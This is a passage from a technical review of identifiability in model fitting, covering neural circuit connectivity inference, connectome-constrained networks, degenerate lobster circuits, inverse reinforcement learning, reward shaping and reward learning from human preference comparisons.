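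If A is distributed symmetrically around zero, A² is uncorrelated with A, so p is 0. If the noise has the same variance as A², q is 1/2. The fitted model therefore includes a nonexistent connection from C to B and misses the real one from A to B. Even unlimited data would not change this result. Replacing pA with pA² would correct the model, but only someone who already knew how A affects B would make that change.

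Das and Fiete (2020) found this kind of error in simulated circuits. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), they arranged neurons in a ring, gave each one the same pattern of connections to its neighbours, and multiplied all the weights by a single number to vary the strength of the recurrent connections. With strong weights, the network produced its own patterns of activity, and a wide range of inference methods inferred connections between neurons that were correlated but not connected, even with unlimited data from every neuron.

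Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes the errors to a mismatch between the circuit's real dynamics and the statistical model, and describes this mismatch as inevitable for real brains. The rule class then doesn't include the true rule, and strong correlations make the resulting errors worse.

As a remedy, Das and Fiete propose suppressing the network's activity with a simple input and recording just after the input ends. This probably helps because the early activity reflects direct connections more clearly, before signals have gone around the circuit many times. The experimenter doesn't need to control each neuron separately. They say that even simple correlations from enough data of this kind could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity.

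When the common driver is unrecorded, researchers often add terms for it to the model. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* (2026) shows that these terms can create a new identifiability problem, because the model can attribute the same activity to a stimulus, another recorded neuron or a hidden source. Common methods biased the estimates systematically in one direction, which is harder to notice than wide scatter around the truth because repeated estimates can agree. Choosing which terms the model needs before estimating their size reduced the errors.

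### What a wiring diagram leaves open

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually made from electron microscope images. It rules out many of the false connections above, but it doesn't determine what the circuit does. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied what it leaves undetermined. They gave a student network the same connections as a teacher network, but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as gain (how strongly a neuron responds to input) and bias (its baseline level of drive). They then trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons.

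For 1,000 neurons, a full table of weights has a million entries, while one gain and one bias per neuron make only 2,000 unknowns. Still, Beiran reports in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* that the connectome alone is often insufficient to determine the dynamics, even for a network known to perform a particular task.

Recording a small number of neurons resolved much of the ambiguity. Students with the right connectome predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, while students without it failed. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the minimum number of recorded neurons depends on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it), not on the size of the network. A circuit with ten such patterns should require recording about the same number of neurons whether it has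 1,000 neurons or 100,000. Their theory also predicts which neurons would be most informative. They applied it to two fruit fly circuits, one that controls movement in the larva and one that tracks the adult's heading.

Predicting an unrecorded neuron's activity is a stricter test than reproducing the training data. Passing it still does not show that the model has recovered the exact parameters, because different gains and biases may produce the same activity, as different values of V and K did for the enzyme.

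Real connectomes also contain less information than these students received. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, explains that people simulating a brain from its wiring must infer whether each connection excites or inhibits, and estimate its strength from the number of synapses. Errors in either carry over into the simulated activity.

Partial knowledge of the wiring can still help. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compares two models of a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one group of neurons, the lPT, receives structured input from another, the ePT. One model, whose connections were unconstrained, largely missed this input and relied on false connections within the lPT, much as Qian and colleagues' student models replaced hidden input with self-excitation. The other model was given which ePT neurons connect to which lPT neurons, but not the strengths of those connections.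 It recovered their signs and the pattern of strengths. After a simulated disturbance, it also settled much as the true circuit did, while the unconstrained model oscillated.

### One rhythm from many circuits

So far there has been one true set of connections to find. In a living species there may be many. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied the pyloric rhythm of lobsters, a repeating sequence of bursts from three types of neuron in a small cluster of nerve cells that controls part of the stomach. They built a simplified circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses, then simulated every combination of

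- five versions of each of two neurons and six versions of the third, and
- five or six strengths for each synapse, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens.

This made 20,250,000 circuits. About 20% produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits (2.2%), all 15 features fell within two standard deviations of their averages in the lobsters.

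Those circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons and almost the full range of strengths for six of the seven synapses. The seventh, from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits, and it is also weak in real lobsters.

The variety remained under a stricter criterion. Prinz and colleagues chose three circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others that matched each to within 10% on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively, and most synapses still varied over their full range. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports a similar result with a simpler type of model neuron. Even among circuits with closely matched timing, seven of 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their permitted range.

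These circuits are not exactly equivalent. Two rhythms that differ by 10% would look different in a precise enough recording, so the number of matching circuits depends on the 15 features and the tolerance. The simulations show that different circuits could produce the rhythm, but not that lobsters' circuits differ this much. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned the inference that they do, based on their own experiments and models. To support it, Prinz and colleagues cite measurements of the same identified neuron in different animals, in which the strengths of individual membrane currents varied severalfold.

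Whether "the true rule" is one parameter set or a family depends on where the observations come from. A recording from one lobster in one session comes from one circuit with particular synapse strengths, and that circuit is the true rule even if many others fit the recording. If the recordings come from 99 lobsters, there may be 99 true rules. Fitting a single circuit to the pooled data could then return one that no lobster has and that may not produce the observed rhythm. For example, suppose a rhythm requires the product of two conductances to be 16, and one animal has conductances of 2 and 8 while another has 8 and 2. A circuit with their average conductances, 5 and 5, would not produce the rhythm because the product is 25.

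For a species, it makes more sense to describe what the parameter sets in the family share, such as a weak synapse from LP to PY, and how their parameters compensate for one another. Predicting how a particular animal will respond to a drug or an injury still requires a single parameter set.

### When trained networks agree

In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same objective also used different mechanisms to switch between rhythms, depending on their random starting weights. Some changed the strength of the rhythms, and others changed how the rhythms interfered with each other.

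Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured this variety in the behaviour, internal dynamics and weights of 3,400 networks trained on four tasks. Harder tasks made the dynamics more alike but the weights more varied, so networks can converge on one way of computing something even as their wiring differs more. Larger networks and structural regularisation, which penalises certain kinds of complexity, reduced the variety.

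Networks can become more alike without getting closer to the true mechanism. A penalty can push every network toward the same wrong solution. In Qian and colleagues' study, the student networks all learned a line attractor because they were too small to represent a chain. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) reports a related result for a standard model of a single neuron, in which the voltage depends on hidden variables that describe the ion channels. Models trained on the injected current and the voltage differed less in the hidden variables they inferred when they had more branches for separate currents, but this did not establish that they had recovered the neuron's dynamics.

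### Choosing a perturbation

A brief push to the recorded neuron would distinguish the 100-neuron chain from its one-neuron student. In the chain, the extra activity fades with time constant τ, because the neuron doesn't excite itself and the push doesn't change activity upstream. The student predicts a time constant of 11.3τ. The difference is largest after about 2.7τ, when 7% of the extra activity remains in the chain and the student predicts 79%.

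Here the experimenter doesn't need to stimulate the hidden neurons, unlike y in the opening example. Which neuron to stimulate depends on what is in doubt. Real circuits are harder to test because a chain's stages may be patterns of activity spread over many neurons. Qian and colleagues leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to target a perturbation to distinguish their two integrators.

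Models that fit ordinary activity often fail to predict the effects of perturbations. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues compared how well generic recurrent networks and networks with biological constraints predicted the effects of optogenetic perturbations, in which light switches genetically modified neurons on or off. The constrained networks made better predictions for perturbations absent from their training data.

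Researchers can also compute the most informative perturbation. *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (2026) alternates between fitting each candidate model to the data so far and finding the input for which the fitted models' predictions differ most. Refitting matters because a model that fails at first may only have had the wrong parameter values. The paper tests the method on real electrical currents from opsins, the light-sensitive proteins used in optogenetics, with three candidate mechanisms. Like Esquivel and colleagues' network for chemical mechanisms, the method can only choose from a given list of candidates, and designing one input to separate more than two models at once remains future work.

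Stimulation can also be part of the training data. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, recordings with known stimulation determine the hidden variables up to an affine transformation, which can shift, rescale or mix them. Their units therefore remain undetermined, as in the opening example when the size of the push is unknown.

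The same work applies the method to recordings from electrodes inside the human skull. A stimulating electrode saturates its own recording channel, so the researchers discard that channel for the trial. Without it, different hidden states can look identical, so their proof also requires data from periods without active stimulation for every set of discarded channels.

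## Rewards inferred from an agent's behaviour

The behaviour of an agent with a goal depends on that goal as well as on its surroundings. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the agent's actions to look for the reward function they maximise. This function assigns a number to each move the agent can make. The agent's policy gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on.

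In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. A reward qualifies if, in every state, taking a different action for one step and then returning to the policy never earns more than following the policy throughout. A reward of zero everywhere qualifies for any behaviour, because every action then earns the same. This zero reward is degenerate both in the usual sense of trivial and in this report's sense.

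Excluding that reward still leaves infinitely many others consistent with the observed behaviour. As Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell chose among them by favouring rewards under which the observed actions score much higher than the alternatives. This preference is an inductive bias that the observations don't support.

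### Reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, that is zero wherever the run ends. Then replace the reward R with

R′ = R + γΦ(next) − Φ(current).

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

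[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The total therefore changes by the same amount whatever the agent does, and the best plan stays the same.

In a corridor of three cells with γ = 0.9, an agent can step left, step right or stay put. Reaching cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and all other moves give 0. If Φ is 1 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere, the reward becomes 0.9 for entering cell 2 from cell 1, −1 for stepping back, and 1 − 1 = 0 for reaching the goal. The table compares the agent's options in cell 2, assuming that it acts optimally after the first move.

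| Move from cell 2 | True reward | Total under true reward | New reward | Total under new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, to the goal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Left, to cell 1 | 0 | 0.81 | −1 | −0.19 |

Every total is lower by 1, so the agent still steps right. In cell 1, where the potential is 0, stepping right is worth 0.9 and staying is worth 0.81 under both rewards. The agent walks to cell 3 under either reward, although the new reward for arriving there is 0.

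Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal behaviour is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. They traced some well-known "bugs" in hand-designed rewards to changes outside this family. Suppose the corridor's designer adds the 0.9 reward for entering cell 2 but forgets the penalties for staying there or leaving it. Walking straight to the goal then earns 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, while moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever earns 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.7.

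The difference between the true reward and the shaped one matters once someone adds a shortcut from cell 1 to cell 3. Under the true reward, the shortcut is worth 1 and the route through cell 2 is worth 0.9, so the agent should take the shortcut. But a learner that has observed only the old corridor has no entry for the shortcut in its reward table. If the table assigns zero reward to unseen moves, an agent trained on it goes through cell 2.

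The shaping formula gives the right answer for the shortcut, 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, but the learner cannot use it because the demonstrations do not reveal Φ. The learner could guess that entering cell 3 gives the same reward from any cell. That guess works if it happened to recover the true reward. If it recovered the shaped reward instead, its table lists 0 for entering cell 3, and the agent again ignores the shortcut.

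### More demonstrations or another environment

A flawless agent's behaviour shows only which move is best, but we can learn more from an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, provided that it makes fewer when more is at stake. Suppose the agent chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(10Q), where Q is the move's total in the tables above. In cell 1, the total for stepping right is 0.09 higher than for staying under both rewards, so the agent is e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as likely to step right as to stay. We could estimate these odds more precisely by observing the agent for longer, but we still couldn't distinguish the two rewards.

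Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how much remains open for a similar kind of imperfect agent. Its policy maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and assign any value v to each state. Exactly one reward then produces both:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state).

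Knowing the policy perfectly therefore provides no information about the values v. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. Changing v has the same effect as shaping the reward.

Changing the discount factor can distinguish the true reward from the shaped one, even when observing the agent for longer cannot. Suppose the agent in the corridor now uses γ = 0.5. Under the true reward, stepping right from cell 1 is worth 0.5 and staying is worth 0.25, so the odds of stepping right rather than staying are e^2.5, or about 12 to 1. Under the shaped table, whose entries still come from γ = 0.9, the two moves are worth 0.9 and 0.45, so the odds are e^4.5, or about 90 to 1.

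Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or different dynamics (the rules for where each action leads). Each policy gives its own formula for f, with its own unknown values v and ṽ. Setting the formulas equal gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. The researchers call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if

w(s) − γ × (average w of the next state) = w̃(s) − γ̃ × (average w̃ of the next state)

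for all states and actions only when w or w̃ is constant. In that case, the equations determine the values up to a constant, and the formula then determines the reward up to a constant. The condition usually holds if the actions have varied enough effects. Near-failures of the condition magnify errors in the estimated policies, so noise can still hide the answer.

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the best behaviour in an environment that runs forever, but it can in the corridor, where the run can end. With an extra 0.2 for every move, staying in cell 2 forever earns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, while stepping to the goal earns 1.2, so the agent never finishes.

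The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried a grid of assumed values with two experts in a toy environment. For every pair of discount factors, some reward fitted both experts, and about 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. With demonstrations from the full set of experts, only the true discount factors gave a reward that fitted.

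Some parts of a reward cannot be recovered from any experiment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that this can happen when the reward depends on variables the agent cannot influence. For example, if an agent enjoys sunshine but has no effect on the weather, its choices need not reveal that preference.

### Choosing the environments

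Amin and Singh asked how quickly an experimenter could find the reward by choosing the environments. Their agent is always optimal, and its rewards belong to states instead of moves. In one of their mazes, the agent takes the shortest path to a location x. This behaviour fits a reward at x alone, but it also fits an additional, smaller reward at a location y on that path. Rearranging the walls reveals that the agent values y and prefers it to x when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If the agent stays where it arrives and γ is 0.9, y must then be worth at least 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% as much as x. A new maze serves the same purpose here as a new starting state did for cellular automata.

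If the experimenter can impose any dynamics, a procedure with two stages finds the whole reward:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. Half of the candidates for the best state drop out each time, so about log₂ d environments find the best of d states. The same procedure finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent, halving the range of possible odds each time. The final odds show where the state lies between worst and best.

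One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 1% of the reward range, about 27 environments are enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven for the gambles. The result does not determine the reward's zero point or units, and it does not apply to an agent whose true reward is constant, because any behaviour is optimal for such an agent.

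Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated 10 × 10 grids in which they could only move walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error at any cell was above 5 even for the best method they tried. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 when each maze was chosen to exclude as many candidate rewards as possible, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random.

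### Which ambiguities matter for which use

An observer may not need the exact reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards would still fit unlimited data of each kind, and whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a given use. It doesn't matter if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result for that use.

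| Unlimited data | What stays open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| The optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same best actions | Yes |
| A policy with mistakes of the kind above | Shaping, and how a move's reward is divided among its possible outcomes | Yes |
| Comparisons of stretches of behaviour, with more mistakes when the totals are close | Rewards of impossible moves | Yes |
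| The same comparisons without mistakes | At least the scale, sometimes much more | Not always |

Comparisons with mistakes are more informative than error-free ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two total rewards are, while error-free comparisons show only their order. For example, three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 3 have the same order as three worth 0, 1 and 1.5. But a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes is worth 1.5 on average in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so it is better than getting the middle outcome for certain only in the first case.

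Using the reward in a different environment is much riskier. Suppose a move leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, so no behaviour distinguishes the two reward functions. If the move always leads to B in the new environment, the first function gives 1 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, the reward functions consistent with the old behaviour can assign any average reward. The shortcut is an example, since behaviour in the old corridor does not limit the reward for taking it.

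This is compatible with the positive result of Cao and colleagues because the two papers use different rule classes. Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the state and the action but not on where the action leads, so the same reward entries apply in both environments. If the reward also depends on the destination, new entries can apply when the dynamics change.

### Preferences and irrationality

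All these results assume a known relation between the agent's reward and its actions, with or without random mistakes. People make systematic mistakes, and an observer may not know which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Their argument runs as follows:

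1. Behaviour reveals at most the person's policy. Any pair of planner and reward that produces the policy fits perfectly.
2. Every reward belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed policy regardless.
3. A preference for simple explanations might select the right pair. Measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
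4. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy. In one, the person wants nothing and simply follows the policy. In another, the person wants only to do whatever they in fact do, and succeeds every time.
5. A pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are.
6. Every pair has an opposite, which reverses the reward and makes the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it receives. It produces the same behaviour and is about as simple.

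A learner that favours simple explanations may therefore settle on an absurd pairing of what someone wants and how rational they are, and it cannot tell whether the person wants something or its opposite. Observing the person in more environments does not help, because one can construct absurd pairings that fit their behaviour in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which no observation can supply.

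Premise 5 is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. They point out that biases vary in detail (irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine), that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour. This is good evidence that the reasonable pair is complex, but the policy is complex too, since it includes the biased behaviour. If brains plan towards stored goals, the shortest program for the policy might contain the reasonable pair, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer.

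The argument also seems to prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could construct an absurd pair with an empty initial state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. Either pair is enough for predicting events or behaviour. The cases differ because a machine that is supposed to help a person get what they want has to separate the reward from the planner, and the brain may have no part that corresponds to a reward.

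Neither reply affects premise 6. A program that picks the lowest number is no longer than one that picks the highest, so simplicity is no reason to prefer a reasonable pair to its opposite. A weak assumption, such as that people get what they want more often than by chance, excludes the opposite. But it does not exclude the possibility that a person wants only to do whatever they do. People judge one another's desires all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share assumptions of this kind.

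### Rewards learned from comparisons

Developers of language models often learn a reward from people's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. They train a reward model to predict the choices, then train the language model to score well. The usual assumption about the people, the Bradley–Terry model, is that they prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Scores of 3 and 1 for two answers to a prompt predict an 88% preference for the first, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, even if the constant differs between prompts (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). This constant is the free number for each state in Cao and colleagues' theorem, with prompts as the states. It does not affect which answer to a prompt is best, but it makes scores for different prompts incomparable. According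 to the same work, scores for answers unlike those in the data are extrapolations.

In tasks with many steps, people often compare short clips of behaviour, and the usual model assumes they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If all clips have the same length, adding 0.2 to every step changes no comparison, but in the corridor it produces an agent that never finishes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that rewards learned under this model often failed to produce near-optimal behaviour, even when learned from the preferences of people trained to judge clips by total reward. The researchers suspect that the preferences did not identify the reward.

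Pooling comparisons from people with different tastes causes another ambiguity. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly. The same happens in a group where all six rankings are equally common, so no number of pairwise comparisons can distinguish the two groups. Full rankings can, because only the first group always puts B in the middle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general proof that rankings of at least three answers are necessary to identify such a mix.

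*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measured how much the learned reward varies when the data stay the same. It trained ten reward models on one dataset and compared their scores for the same answers. The variance ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and a score difference of 2 between two answers corresponds to an 88% preference for the higher-scoring one. Some of this variance may come from the arbitrary constant that each model can add to all its scores for a prompt. The variance of the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt would be a better measure, because the constant cancels.

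Ranking answers to the same prompt avoids the problem. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), reward models from five random seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.011 in their overall benchmark score, but 0.072 on the part that depends on subtle differences between answers. The overall score therefore hid most of the disagreement, much as in the underspecified pipelines of D'Amour and colleagues.

More varied data can help here too. If the answers people prefer are always longer and more accurate, their comparisons do not show which quality they value. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that one can recover the features that matter, up to a reversible re-encoding, from suitable datasets that differ only in the irrelevant features.

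### Rewards inferred from language models

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to a finished language model to infer what its training had rewarded. *IR³* (2026) compares such a model with its version from before the reward training. It assumes that training multiplied each answer's probability by e^r, where r is the answer's reward, and by a constant factor for each prompt. If an answer's probability rose from 0.05 to 0.20, its reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 plus a constant shared by all answers to that prompt.

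Under this assumption, the two models' probabilities determine the reward except for the constants. But the assumption describes a planner, and if training stopped early or never sampled some answers, the ratios between these probabilities depend on the training process as well as the reward. The probabilities alone cannot separate the two effects.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried to measure how far the data determine the inferred reward. They trained a language model to be less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and paired its answers with those of the original model. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, and the method returns a probability distribution over the weights rather than a single set. This distribution starts out wide. The researchers report that it narrowed as data arrived over successive rounds,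 which they take as evidence of decreasing ambiguity.

Their measure, the log determinant of the covariance matrix, can fall while part of the reward stays completely undetermined. If the variance of one weight drops from 1 to 0.01 and that of another stays at 1, the measure falls by 4.6, even though the data have not reduced the uncertainty about the second weight.

The approximation they use can also hide the ambiguity, because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always change together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. In a simplified version with normal distributions, where each weight starts with variance 1 and the data contribute a precision of 99 on the sum, the true variance of each weight is still about 0.5, but the approximation gives 0.01. As with the enzyme's V and K, varying one parameter while holding the other fixed makes both look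 well determined.

Bou and colleagues then retrained the original model with the average inferred reward, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. This is a demanding test of functional accuracy, because training can exploit errors in a reward. But Skalse and colleagues' reasoning implies that many different rewards could pass it when the prompts and the starting model are similar. A stricter test would be to find features that always occur together in the data, write prompts that separate them, and compare the inferred reward with the classifier's output on the answers.
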